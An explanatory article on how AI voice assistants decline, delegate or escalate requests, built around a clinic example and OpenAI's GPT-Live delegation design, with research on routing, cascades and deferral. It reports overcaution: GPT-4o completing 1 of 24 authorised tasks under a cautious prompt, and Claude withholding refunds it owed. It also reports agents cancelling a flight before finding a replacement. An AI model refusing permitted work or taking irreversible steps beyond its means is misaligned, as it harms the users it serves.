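# When an AI assistant cannot do a task itself: declining, handing it on, and telling the user

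## What an assistant can do when a request exceeds its own means

Many AI assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks through speech or text now have two layers. The *front model*, which talks with the user, is fast and sometimes small enough to run on a phone. The *backend* does the work that the front model cannot do. It may be a larger model, an agent (a model that works through a task with tools), or another service such as an ordinary booking system. The front model's *local capability* is what it can do alone, with its own knowledge, reasoning and tools. Difficulties arise when a request exceeds this capability.

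Suppose a patient rings a clinic and asks its voice assistant to move an appointment to Thursday and check whether the patient's insurer covers it. The model that speaks to the patient can talk fluently about both tasks, but it has no access to the calendar or the insurance policy. It has six options for handling the request.

| Option | What the caller hears | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | "Done. Your appointment is on Thursday now, and your plan covers it." | Nothing. The old appointment stands and nobody has looked at the policy. |
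| Try with what it has | "Most plans cover a follow-up visit, but yours may differ. I can't change the booking from here." | The caller has some general knowledge. The old appointment stands. |
| Ask a question | "Do you mean the check-up or the physiotherapy?" | Nothing yet, though the next step may now be possible. |
| Decline | "I can't see the calendar or your policy, so I can't do either of those." | Nothing, and the caller knows it. |
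| Hand on to a backend | "I'm checking that," and some seconds later an answer | A stronger model or a booking service is at work, if the request really went out. |
| Pass the caller to a person | "I'll put you through to the front desk," and then a wait | A receptionist takes over, with or without an account of the request. |

An assistant that can't check the clinic's calendar shouldn't guess whether Thursday is free, but a language model can produce a false answer as easily as a true one. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests for this failure. Every question in it needs a tool, such as a database or a source of live data, and the model can answer outright, call a tool, ask a follow-up question, or say that it cannot answer. An outright answer always counts as a hallucination, meaning invented content. By the same rule, telling the clinic's caller that Thursday is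 free would be a hallucination even if it happened to be true, because the model had no way to find out. A model can also invent tool calls or parts of them, as when it calls a calendar tool that nobody gave it, or fills in "10 a.m." because the tool requires a time and the caller named none.

Trying with the means it has is more defensible. General knowledge about health plans can help the caller, provided the assistant makes clear that it is describing plans in general. Attempts that change something in the world are riskier. In *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), leading models cancelled a user's flight before finding that no suitable replacement existed, then reported the failure to the user, who was left without a flight. A clinic assistant with only half the access it needs could similarly give up a Tuesday appointment before finding that Thursday is full.

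Handing on, or *delegation*, means that the front model passes the request to a backend and stays in charge of the conversation. When the assistant transfers a caller to a person, such as a receptionist, it leaves the conversation, so the information it passes on matters a good deal. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends that such a handoff include what the agent attempted, which condition it could not meet and what the person now has to decide. Without this information, the caller has to start again with the receptionist.

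An *acknowledgement* is anything the assistant says between receiving a request and having a result, usually "I'm checking that." *Prompting GPT-Live*, OpenAI's developer guide to its voice model, points out that a spoken promise like this does not confirm that any backend work has started.

Delegation can also be wasteful. *Needless delegation* means handing on a task that the front model could have done itself. If the caller asks the assistant to repeat the new time and the front model sends that request to the backend, the caller waits and the clinic pays for an answer that was already in the conversation. Sometimes the backend can't do the task either. In OpenAI's sample instructions for a booking assistant, the backend can check available times and create, change or cancel bookings, but the list doesn't mention insurance. A backend like that could move the appointment but, like the front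 model, couldn't help with the policy. The sensible reply to this caller may be to hand on the request to move the appointment and decline the insurance request.

### Four kinds of limit

Which option makes sense depends on what the front model lacks.

The assistant may lack the ability to do the task. Suppose a clinic has the caller's insurance policy on file and the front model can read it, but coverage depends on an exclusion that refers to a definition, which refers to a schedule at the back. A small model may well misread that chain, whereas the stronger backend model, which was built to handle such cases, would follow it.

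The assistant may lack a tool that the task requires. Without a connection to the calendar, no model can see Thursday's openings, however capable it is. Delegating the task helps only if the backend has that connection.

The assistant may lack information. For example, a caller with two appointments may ask to move one without saying which. Passing the request to a backend won't help unless the records show which one the caller meant, and the quickest remedy is to ask the caller.

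The assistant may also lack permission. Its tools may work and the details may be complete, but moving the appointment at a day's notice will cost the caller a fee that nobody has agreed to.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian classify the gaps in a similar way for agents that act through tools, and match each gap with a response. If a required detail is missing, the agent should ask for that detail by name. Their example is a payroll assistant that is told to "give Sarah a bonus" but doesn't know which Sarah, how much or why. If the agent guesses, it makes a decision that belongs to the employer. If the agent can't confirm something the user doesn't know either, such as whether a booking change went through, it should run one limited check and hand the matter to a person if the check settles nothing. If the next step would commit the user to something, the agent should prepare everything, state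 exactly what it is about to do, and wait for approval. They want the operator to decide in advance which actions need approval, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive, and other people can talk it into treating a risky step as routine.

Their scheme has no place for a plain lack of ability, and test designers have written less about it too. Liu and colleagues gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one to carry out and one to leave alone, and counted a pair as passed only if the model got both right. Models passed an average of 61% of pairs where the obstacle was a "capability limitation", meaning a missing or broken tool, and 40% where it was a gap in the information. These figures suggest that agents notice a missing tool more readily than a missing or contradictory fact. They don't show whether a model notices that its own reasoning is too weak for an insurance clause.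 There is reason to expect that to be harder, since a misread clause produces no error message.

### Declining and refusal

*Declining* means telling the user that the assistant cannot do the task because it lacks the ability or tools. *Refusal* means not doing a task because a rule forbids it, whether or not the assistant could do it. If the clinic's assistant has the policy open and understands it, but the clinic does not allow the assistant to give opinions on coverage, its "no" is a refusal. A missing permission differs from both because the caller can supply it by saying yes, but cannot lift the clinic's rule.

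Researchers use these terms more loosely. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) calls all of these cases refusals and divides them into "cannot" and "should not", with missing information and missing context under "cannot". *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer, which covers both saying "I don't know" and refusing because of possible harm. Liu and colleagues, who study agents, also count asking for clarification and holding back a critical action as abstention. *Abstention* is best kept as the testers' umbrella term for choosing not to answer or act, which includes declining and asking a question.

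Users often cannot tell whether an assistant is unable or unwilling to help, since "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is used for both. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the reasons the models gave when they did not comply. About 70% of those replies gave a moral reason, 6% cited the provider's rules, 1% claimed a lack of capability, and 23% gave no reason. Because all the requests were harmful, the shares would be very different on a clinic's phone line. The reason a model stated also may not be the real one. Still, callers need a reason to decide what to do next. A caller who is told only "I can't" may spend five minutes rephrasing a question that the assistant cannot answer because it has no access to the policy, instead of ringing the insurer.

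An assistant can hand on a task it is unable to do, but not one that a rule forbids, because sending that task to a backend that will do it anyway gets around the rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave now contains a note that the model should not circumvent prohibitions through delegation or indirect action.

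### Why assistants have two layers

In a spoken conversation, the main reason to hand work on is speed. A caller notices a two-second pause, and careful reasoning or a database search can take far longer. OpenAI says its current voice system gives priority to keeping audio flowing in both directions, while heavier reasoning and tool use run separately. The front model, which talks to the caller, has to be quick, but it can run in a data centre like any other model.

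An assistant on a phone, such as Apple's Siri, works under physical constraints. *Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists a few gigabytes of memory, a battery, and an intermittent wireless connection. A model that fits on the device has up to a few billion parameters (the numbers set during training), while the strongest cloud models have hundreds of billions or more. Cloud providers charge by the amount of text and cap how much a customer may send. In health care and finance, privacy rules can forbid sensitive data from leaving the device, regardless of budget.

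Some of these reasons conflict. Running a model on the phone drains the battery, which is a reason to send work to the cloud, while privacy is a reason to keep it on the device. Dividing the work is worthwhile because many turns in a conversation are easy. In one experiment that Yuan and colleagues report, a small model on the device and GPT-4o in the cloud shared a long conversation about text and images, and a trained program chose which model handled each turn. The pair matched the quality of the cloud model alone, with 35% less delay and 45% lower cost. Both models are old now and the percentages will not carry over to current ones, but the savings came from keeping easy turns on the device, and conversations still include easy turns.

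### Who takes the decision

*Routing* means choosing which model handles a request, whoever or whatever does the choosing. There are at least four candidates.

The front model can decide for itself whether to escalate a request. Yuan and colleagues describe training an on-device model to do this by rewarding it when its own answer is right and penalizing it each time it escalates to the cloud. The model starts on the problem and judges from its own reasoning whether to continue. Alternatively, a separate router, usually a small classifier, can read the request before any model has worked on it and predict which model offers the best balance of quality, delay and cost. This takes less computation, but the router has only the wording of the request to go on. "Check whether my insurer covers it" is short and plain even when the policy is hard to read. Yuan and colleagues say that models which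 try first escalate much more accurately than classifiers do, though the work they cite for the method is largely their own.

A safety classifier, a program that screens requests for danger, may block a request before any model answers it. In about 2% of the cases in Li and colleagues' study, a filter appeared to have blocked the request, and an error message came back instead of a reply. An operator can also use *fallback*, which moves a request to another model when the first is blocked or unavailable. The second model is usually weaker, whereas delegation normally moves a request to a more capable one, though the replies may sound the same to the user in both cases.

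Finally, OpenAI leaves some decisions to the application, the developer's own software around the models. These include permissions, confirmations, and whether backend work continues after the caller interrupts. The application's setup can also determine before a call whether requests will be declined. In Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice assistants, if a developer connects GPT-Live without configuring a backend, the assistant declines every request it tries to hand on.

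Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian have some evidence that at least the permission check belongs in the application. They compared two ways of making agents pause before risky steps, an instruction in the model's prompt and a check in the surrounding software that runs before each tool call. With the instruction alone, GPT-4o became so cautious that it completed only 1 of 24 explicitly authorised tasks, down from 19 with no instruction. With the software check it completed 22, and the check also stopped more of the hazardous actions. Twenty-four tasks is a small sample, and some of the other models responded well to the instruction. But the drop is too large to be explained by chance, and a developer who relied on the prompt would not have known in advance how their model would respond.

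What should happen to the request and what the assistant should tell the user about it are separate questions. An assistant can get the first right and the second wrong, for instance by passing the insurance question to the right backend while letting the caller believe that nothing has left the clinic. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's revised rules as asking for honesty about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Passing a request to another model is clearly something the assistant does, but it is much less clear whether honesty requires the assistant to mention it unasked. Some callers only want to know about Thursday, while others would mind a great deal that another company's model has read their policy.

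## How a voice assistant passes work to a stronger model

GPT-Live is OpenAI's family of front models for spoken conversation. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in July 2026 and opened it to outside developers in September, so a clinic could now build its phone line on it. The review site Yelp already uses it in a service that takes calls about reservations and food orders, according to a Yelp executive in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). OpenAI has also published its suggested instructions for the front model, which show how a request passes from the caller to the backend and back.

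### A front model that listens while it talks

ChatGPT's first voice mode used one model to turn speech into text, another to write a reply and a third to read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls the responses "slow and stilted". The first mode's successor, Advanced Voice Mode, did everything in one model, but it waited for silence before answering and could mistake a pause for the end of the user's turn. It also had to do its own reasoning.

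GPT-Live is *full duplex*, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. The model chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can also choose to hand on a request, so in principle backend work can start while the user is still talking.

The front model can do fairly little alone. Its knowledge stops at 31 July 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, a reference page for developers. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the launch, adds that the model cannot run code and lacks broad access to tools except through the models it delegates to. The model is also less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, the strongest backend that ChatGPT's voice mode had at launch.

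### The delegation policy

A developer who builds on GPT-Live writes a *delegation policy* into the front model's prompt. OpenAI's template has three parts: a list of what the backend can do, when to hand a request on, and when not to. The front model relies on that list to decide what to hand on. The developer sets up the backend's tools separately, so the list can stop matching them. If the clinic gives its backend an insurance lookup but forgets to add it to the policy, the front model is unlikely to hand on requests that need it.

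The table applies OpenAI's sample policy for a booking assistant to the clinic.

| Situation | What the front model should do | What the caller might say |
|---|---|---|
| The caller asks about free times, or wants to make, change or cancel a booking | Hand on | "Can you move me to Thursday?" |
| The caller corrects a booking task that is already under way | Hand on again | "Sorry, I meant Friday." |
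| A simple reply won't do, because the answer takes careful reasoning | Hand on | "I need both appointments on one day, two hours apart, and my bus leaves at four." |
| The caller says hello or wants to hear a result again | Answer directly | "What time did you say?" |
| The request is too vague to act on | Ask a short question | "Can you sort out next week for me?" |
| The backend has not finished | Wait, and do not guess the result | "So is Thursday free?" |

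OpenAI's general template also lets the front model answer from a "still-current result". That works for repeating the time of a confirmed booking. It is riskier when the caller asks whether the two o'clock slot is still open, because another patient may have taken it since the backend last checked the calendar. A careful developer would add a line to the template about how quickly calendar results go out of date.

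The policy handles the patient's insurance question badly. None of the backend's listed tools covers it, but it arguably needs careful reasoning, which the policy treats as a reason to hand it on. A front model that follows the policy here would leave the caller waiting for nothing.

The sample has conditions for delegating, answering directly and asking a question, but no rule for declining a request that neither model can fulfil. OpenAI's advice on testing has the same gap. It suggests trying the policy on requests that need the backend, replies the voice model can handle by itself, and corrections to work in progress. Developers can fill the gap only for requests they foresee, by adding a line such as "We cannot check insurance coverage. Tell the caller to ring the insurer."

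### From the caller to the backend and back

When the patient asks for Thursday, the front model should generate a special token that the surrounding software treats as a request for backend work. OpenAI tells developers to use the token's exact name in the policy instead of an ordinary phrase such as "delegate to the backend". The model has to generate the token before it gives any answer that depends on the backend's work. Speech is a separate output, so the model can say "I'm checking that" without having sent a request.

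Next, the backend needs the caller's request. If OpenAI runs the backend, GPT-Live supplies the context of the conversation. If the developer runs it, the developer's software receives a notice with a timestamp and an identifier, but not the request itself. OpenAI explains that the software must reconstruct the task from the running transcript and its own records. It needs the preceding question to interpret a caller's "yes", and "Thursday, not Friday" replaces an instruction that may already have gone out. Transcripts also contain mistakes, so OpenAI's sample prompt for the backend includes an instruction to ask about an unclear detail instead of guessing.

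Some of those mistakes should become rarer. GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI opened to developers in November, recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better, according to *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Recognising digits correctly matters when a backend must look up a patient number. Following instructions better should also help the model keep to a delegation policy, although OpenAI describes the improvement only in general terms.

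While the backend looks for an open appointment, the front model can keep talking with the caller. By default, it acknowledges the handover aloud. A developer who runs the backend can cancel that acknowledgement by sending the model an empty, silent update in time. OpenAI lets the developer delay the acknowledgement so the update has time to arrive, and its example uses a delay of 800 milliseconds. A clinic might prefer silence if its lookups usually finish before the model could finish saying "I'm checking that."

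The developer's software then chooses how each piece of information reaches the front model:

- *Commentary* is text for the model to say aloud. OpenAI trained the model to paraphrase it.
- *Thinking* is silent when it arrives, but the model can draw on it in later replies.
- *Instructions* change how the model behaves, for example by making it stop talking about a request that the software has blocked.

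OpenAI illustrates the difference with a Thursday appointment. During the search, the application silently sends the front model "Checking Thursday availability. No appointment has been booked." If the caller asks whether the booking is done, the model has the information to answer no. After the calendar confirms the change, the application sends "Your appointment is confirmed for Thursday at 2:00 PM" as commentary, and the model tells the caller in its own words.

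Paraphrasing works in conversation, but when a notice's exact wording matters, the developer has to control the audio playback. Even after the backend task finishes, the caller may not have heard the result, because they may have talked over it or hung up.

Corrections complicate this arrangement. If the caller says "Sorry, Friday" during the Thursday search, the front model should pass the new request to the backend, but talking over the assistant does not stop the search already running. That search continues until the developer's software cancels it, and if its result arrives after the correction, the software must discard it. If a reply from the calendar gets lost, the first booking attempt may still have succeeded, so the software should check the calendar before retrying to avoid booking the patient twice.

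### Who runs the backend and who checks permissions

OpenAI offers two ways to run the backend, and the developer picks one at the start of a session. With *Responses delegation*, named after OpenAI's interface for its text models, OpenAI runs the backend. The developer chooses a model, writes its instructions and registers its tools. GPT-Live prepares each request and brings the result directly into the conversation. OpenAI suggests starting with GPT-6 Luna and trying GPT-6 Sol for more complex tasks.

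Under *client delegation*, the developer's own software runs the backend, which can be any model, agent or service, including another company's. OpenAI's example is a travel assistant that sends flight status questions to an airline's service and itinerary changes to a separate planning agent. The front model decides whether to hand a request on, and the developer's software decides where it goes.

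In both arrangements the developer's application checks permissions. With client delegation this is simple, because the backend's work runs through the developer's software. With Responses delegation it depends on the tool. To use the clinic's own booking function, the backend issues a call and waits while the clinic's software checks that the patient may change this appointment and has accepted any fee. But tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search, file search and code execution, run automatically and return their results without any input from the application. A clinic that registers web search has therefore given permission in advance, and has no approval step where it could stop a search that includes a patient's diagnosis.

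Client delegation also lets the developer review what comes back. If the backend returns a patient's whole record in answer to a question about a time, the clinic's software can cut it down before the front model sees it. But client delegation takes more work, since the developer must keep the conversation's history, build each request and match each result to the right task.

Neither arrangement gives the developer direct control over the decision to delegate. For instance, one setting forces the backend to use a tool, but it takes effect only after the front model has handed the request on. OpenAI directs developers to the prompt to influence the handover itself, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found that prompts are an uneven means of control.

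### A version that sends the whole conversation

Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, announced a similar pair of models as a research preview in May 2026, two months before GPT-Live. The company's *Interaction Models* describes a front model, called an interaction model, that alternates between 200 milliseconds of input and 200 milliseconds of output. These slices are so short that the model seems to listen, watch and speak at the same time. When a task needs deeper reasoning than it can produce instantly, it delegates to a background model, which does the reasoning, web searches and other work with tools.

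This front model is far too big for a phone, with 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at any moment. The company says its larger models are still too slow for live conversation.

The two companies differ most in what they send the backend. Thinking Machines' front model sends the full conversation with every handover. With OpenAI's client delegation, the backend receives only what the developer's software sends. If a patient says, "Then make it the same day as my husband's," a backend with the full conversation can find the husband's appointment, which came up two minutes earlier. A backend that received only the latest sentence cannot. But the full conversation also includes anything the patient mentioned in passing about symptoms or money. Sharing these details matters little if one company runs both models inside one system, but it matters more if the backend belongs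 to someone else.

The systems also differ in how they return results. The background model sends its output piece by piece, and the interaction model brings each piece into the conversation at a moment that suits what the user is doing. GPT-Live's client delegation gives the developer's software more control, because the software marks each update as something to say aloud or something to keep as context.

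### What handing on adds

*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that GPT-Live-1 scored much higher than Advanced Voice Mode on two tests when it ran at its high reasoning setting with GPT-5.5 Thinking as the backend. GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% against 45.3% on *GPQA*, a test of expert-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and 75.2% against 0.7% on *BrowseComp*, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web.

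They compare a new system with an old one, though, and delegation is only one of the differences. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing GPT‑Live* that Advanced Voice Mode ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The newer system would probably have done better on science questions even without a backend. GPT-Live-1's score with delegation switched off would help show what delegation contributed. The score of GPT-5.5 Thinking alone would also help, since a gap between it and the pair's score would show how much is lost in the handover.

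Thinking Machines comes closer to a proper comparison by testing the same front model with and without a background agent. On *BigBench Audio*, a set of spoken reasoning problems, the model answered 75.7% correctly alone and 96.5% with the agent. The agent therefore accounts for the gain, and it removed about six in seven errors.

Other voice models reach the same accuracy by reasoning before they speak. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, an earlier voice model available to developers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live both scored 96.6% on BigBench Audio with extended reasoning. But the reasoning makes them slower to respond. In a separate test of how quickly a model begins its reply, GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.63 seconds at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini took 0.94 seconds at its high setting, while Thinking Machines' model took 0.40 seconds. These times cover only the start of the reply, so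 a caller whose question goes to the background model still has to wait for the answer, though not in silence.

Even a clean comparison of this kind doesn't show whether the front model chooses well when to delegate. Every GPQA question is hard, so a front model that handed on every request, even simple greetings, would score as well as one that chose carefully. GPT-Live-1 costs five cents a minute and the backend's work is charged on top, so needless delegation would raise the clinic's bill without affecting the GPQA score. A test of the decision to delegate would need a mix of easy and hard requests, a record of which ones the front model could have handled alone, and a penalty each time it delegated needlessly or failed to delegate when it should have.

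The scores OpenAI published for developers in September have a related problem, because they measure the front model and its backend together. With GPT-6 Astra as its backend, GPT-Live-1 came first on *Tau3*, a test built from spoken customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. For a different test of tool use, OpenAI paired it with GPT-6 Terra. These tasks are much closer to the clinic's than GPQA is, but a developer who swaps in a weaker backend may get a lower score even if the front model makes the same decisions. The pass rate also doesn't distinguish between failures where the front model misheard the customer, where it didn't hand the task on, and where the backend made the mistake.

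### What the system card tests

OpenAI ran the safety evaluations in its July system card with delegation switched on, because that is how people use the product. Most of them measure whether the system responds safely to requests about topics such as self-harm, illicit behaviour or sexual content. One set came from real voice conversations that users had agreed to share. On its questions about illicit behaviour, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.74. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI built this set around cases the older models handled poorly, which biases any comparison towards the new ones.

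A second set used synthetic speech to cover rarer and harder situations. On this set, GPT-Live-1 did better than its predecessor in all eight categories, scoring 0.84 on mental health compared with 0.57.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that, without delegating, neither GPT-Live-1 nor its smaller version could plausibly reach the "High" level of risk in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. When either model delegates, OpenAI relies on the safeguards of the model that receives the work and on automated monitors that can interrupt or end the call.

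That reasoning is sound for requests that reach the backend. If the front model instead answers a delicate medical question it should have handed on, the caller gets the front model's judgment and safety training, without GPT-5.5's safeguards. The content tests would catch some of these cases, since they grade the final response whichever model produced it. But the card has no figures for how often the front model hands requests on, how often it fails to when it should, or how often it does so needlessly. OpenAI's policy also forbids the model from guessing while it waits, but OpenAI did not report a test of whether it does.

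The July results also describe one particular pairing of front model and backend. In ChatGPT, OpenAI chose the backend and could vouch for its safety training, but a developer using client delegation may connect a model that OpenAI has never tested. The front model has also changed. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of such reports, lists a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1.

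## Three views on what to do: decline, try first, or hand on at once

Suppose the clinic now keeps its patients' insurance policies on file, where both the front model and the backend can read them. A patient asks whether her plan covers physiotherapy, and finding the answer requires following a chain of cross-references. The front model has a fair chance of following them correctly, and the backend has a better chance.

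The front model could tell the patient that it can't answer reliably. It could read the policy itself and call on the backend only if it gets stuck. Or it could hand the question on straight away. Each option has good arguments for being the default, and each can fail in a different way. The choice arises only when the backend could plausibly do the task. If neither model could read the policy, the assistant would have to decline.

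### Declining

A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. If an assistant wrongly tells a patient that her plan covers a treatment, she may book six sessions and get a bill for all of them. If it says it can't answer reliably, she loses a minute and can still choose whom to ask next. An assistant that hands the question on makes that choice for her. She may prefer to ask the insurer, which makes the final decision on her claim, or she may not want another company's model to read her policy.

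The theory of when a machine should decline is older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters, that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Rejecting more inputs reduces errors, and Chow described the rule that gives the fewest errors for a given rejection rate.

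Researchers often state the rule by giving a right answer a penalty of 0, a wrong answer a penalty of 1, and declining a penalty of *c*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. Declining has the lower penalty whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *c*, so the model should answer only if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the model must be more than 80% sure. The model then needs to estimate only whether its chance of being right is above 80%, because it should answer at 88% just as it should at 96%.

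Since *c* is the harm of declining relative to the harm of an error, the confidence threshold depends on the question. The assistant can answer a question about parking when it is fairly sure, because a wrong answer does little harm, but it should be much surer about coverage, where a wrong answer can cost the patient hundreds of dollars. The rule also depends on accurate confidence. If a model is 90% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will exceed the 80% threshold and answer when it should have declined.

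The usual objection to this view is that it leads to needless declining. Designers can easily overlook the harm this does, because a patient who gives up and rings someone else leaves no error in the records. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, describes a customer-support test in which Anthropic planted two contradictory rules in the prompt: always refund within policy, and never refund without escalation. Claude Opus 5.5 withheld four refunds it owed while it asked the customers to confirm. Four refunds in a staged test are weak evidence, but the effect was far larger in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's test, where the cautious prompt nearly stopped GPT-4o from working. Both models could do the work, but their instructions held them back.

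Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every rejected case, whoever picks it up. That is reasonable if rejected cases always go to the same clerk. But an assistant with a backend has to consider how good the backend is, which the rule leaves out.

### Trying first

Most requests to an assistant are routine, and using a large model for them is wasteful. A *cascade* avoids this by letting a cheap model answer first and calling a stronger one only when the first answer looks doubtful. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes a cascade called AutoMix, in which a small model writes an answer and then checks it. The resulting confidence determines whether a larger model takes over.

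The savings can be large. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades on educational scoring, with each small model stating its confidence in its score. A cascade of two Claude models cut the cost by 76% and the median delay by 61%, compared with sending everything to the larger model. There was no statistically clear loss of quality for this pair, but the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a modest loss.

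A cascade can also give more accuracy for the same money. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Cascades of two models scored 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points higher than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. An assistant with a front model and one backend therefore gets nearly all of the benefit.

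Privacy is another reason to try first. If a model on the patient's phone can answer her question, her policy doesn't have to leave the phone. In AI Engineer's *The State of Model Routing* (2026), a write-up of a conference panel, NVIDIA's Carter Abdallah suggests detecting sensitive information and processing it on the device. He adds that the device could anonymise the data before sending harder work to the cloud. Trying first protects the patient's data only when the attempt succeeds, because the policy still leaves the phone if the model escalates the question.

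The more serious problem is undetected failure. A cascade relies on *calibration*, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. An underconfident front model escalates easy cases and loses the savings, while an overconfident one keeps hard cases and gets them wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that this loss of accuracy is silent. In the scoring experiment, a cascade of Gemini models lost quality by a statistically clear margin because the smaller model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its scores were right. Developers can look for other signals, but some obvious ones are weak, such as the model's uncertainty over each successive word, which *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) calls "blind" in small models.

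Trying first doesn't always save money either. On the same panel, Alex Atallah of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, said that Claude Opus did about three times better than the much smaller Claude Haiku on a test of command-line tasks, at a tenth of the cost. He said a small model can lose its price advantage on unfamiliar tasks through repeated tool calls and unproductive loops. He didn't give the model versions or say how he calculated the cost, so the ratio is only anecdotal.

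Martin's customer-support test supports the opposite conclusion. Opus 5 at a low effort setting handled tickets with 98.9% accuracy for 2.6 cents each. The smaller Sonnet 5 cost 1 cent per ticket but was only 88.9% accurate. After Claude added routing rules and a reference to the refund cap to its prompt, Sonnet 5 matched Opus 5's accuracy at no extra cost. However, Claude had tuned the prompt on those same tickets, and the final version scored 90.5% on 14 others. The clinic's calls are more like support tickets than command-line work, so a small model that takes the calls first would probably still be cheaper there.

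### Handing on at once

If the backend will do the work anyway, a failed local attempt only adds to the wait. In a spoken conversation, it may also give the patient a wrong answer. She might hear that her plan covers physiotherapy, then hear a correction ten seconds later and not know which to believe. If she hangs up before the correction, she will have only the wrong answer.

An early attempt can also send the work in the wrong direction. Anthropic offers developers a tool that lets a cheaper "executor" model consult a stronger "advisor" partway through a task. The advisor reads the whole conversation and returns a short plan. The executor then continues the task itself rather than handing it over, but it still has to decide when to ask for help. Anthropic's developer guide, *Advisor tool*, explains that the first consultation usually helps most, before the executor has settled on an approach.

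Advice from Opus more than doubled Haiku's score on the web-research test BrowseComp, from 19.7% to 41.2%, according to Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026). Haiku with Opus's advice still scored well below Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, but cost 85% less per task.

Research on *learning to defer* covers the case that Chow's rule leaves out, where a particular expert is available to take over. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces the fixed penalty for declining with the expert's chance of error. In the simplest version, the model hands a case on when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. The developer can add a penalty for asking the expert. So a model that is only 50% sure should keep the case if the expert would do worse, but one that is 85% sure should hand it on if the expert is right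 99% of the time and the penalty for asking is small.

The expert may also have information that the model lacks, which makes it hard for the model to predict when the expert will do better. For instance, the clinic's front model has no access to the calendar, so it can't predict which booking requests will be simple for the backend.

Mozannar and Sontag also argue that a model should learn its task and its deferral rule together. They describe a population with two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger group. A simple model trained on everyone does badly on both groups. If it learns alongside the deferral rule, it can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. By the same logic, it would be better to make a clinic's front model very reliable at the short exchanges it keeps than to teach it insurance clauses that it will always hand on. This kind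 of training needs a record of the expert's past decisions, and a developer who switches to a different backend would need a new record. GPT-Live's delegation policy contains only a written list of what the backend can do, not a record of its past decisions.

The later paper *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns both which expert should handle a case and what information that expert should receive, with a penalty for each. A clinic could use such a system to decide whether to send the backend the whole conversation or only the last question, and set a high penalty for sending anything that mentions a diagnosis.

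Handing on at once requires the front model to judge a task before attempting it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) suggests that this is feasible, at least for mathematics. It uses a *probe*, a small program that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the answer will be right, before the model has written anything. When the probe sent doubtful questions to a larger model, the two models together matched the larger one's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. The scoring experiment saved 76%, but the tasks and models are too different for a fair comparison.

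The corresponding risk is needless delegation, and Anthropic's measurements show how hard it is to adjust how often a model delegates. An executor with only its built-in guidance tends to ask for help too rarely on coding tasks. When Anthropic added a reminder before the second turn, Haiku 4.5's pass rate rose by about 7 percentage points, but Haiku called the advisor immediately in 98% of the reminded attempts. On tasks where an executor would normally have waited until the seventh turn or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic warns that a call made before the executor has read the problem can take the place of a better one later.

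Anthropic also tried requiring the executor to consult the advisor before it first changes a file, even for a one-line edit. The prompt calls this "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". Close variants of the prompt containing this rule raised Haiku's pass rate on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on web research by about 4. With Opus as the executor, a similar prompt helped on tasks where the model had been asking too rarely but caused needless consultations elsewhere, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

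A fixed rule therefore seems to work best when the developer can identify in advance which kinds of task need help. A clinic's front model could hand on every question about coverage and every change to a booking, and answer greetings itself. It would only need to detect that a patient has asked about an insurance clause, not estimate how well it could answer.

### A worked example

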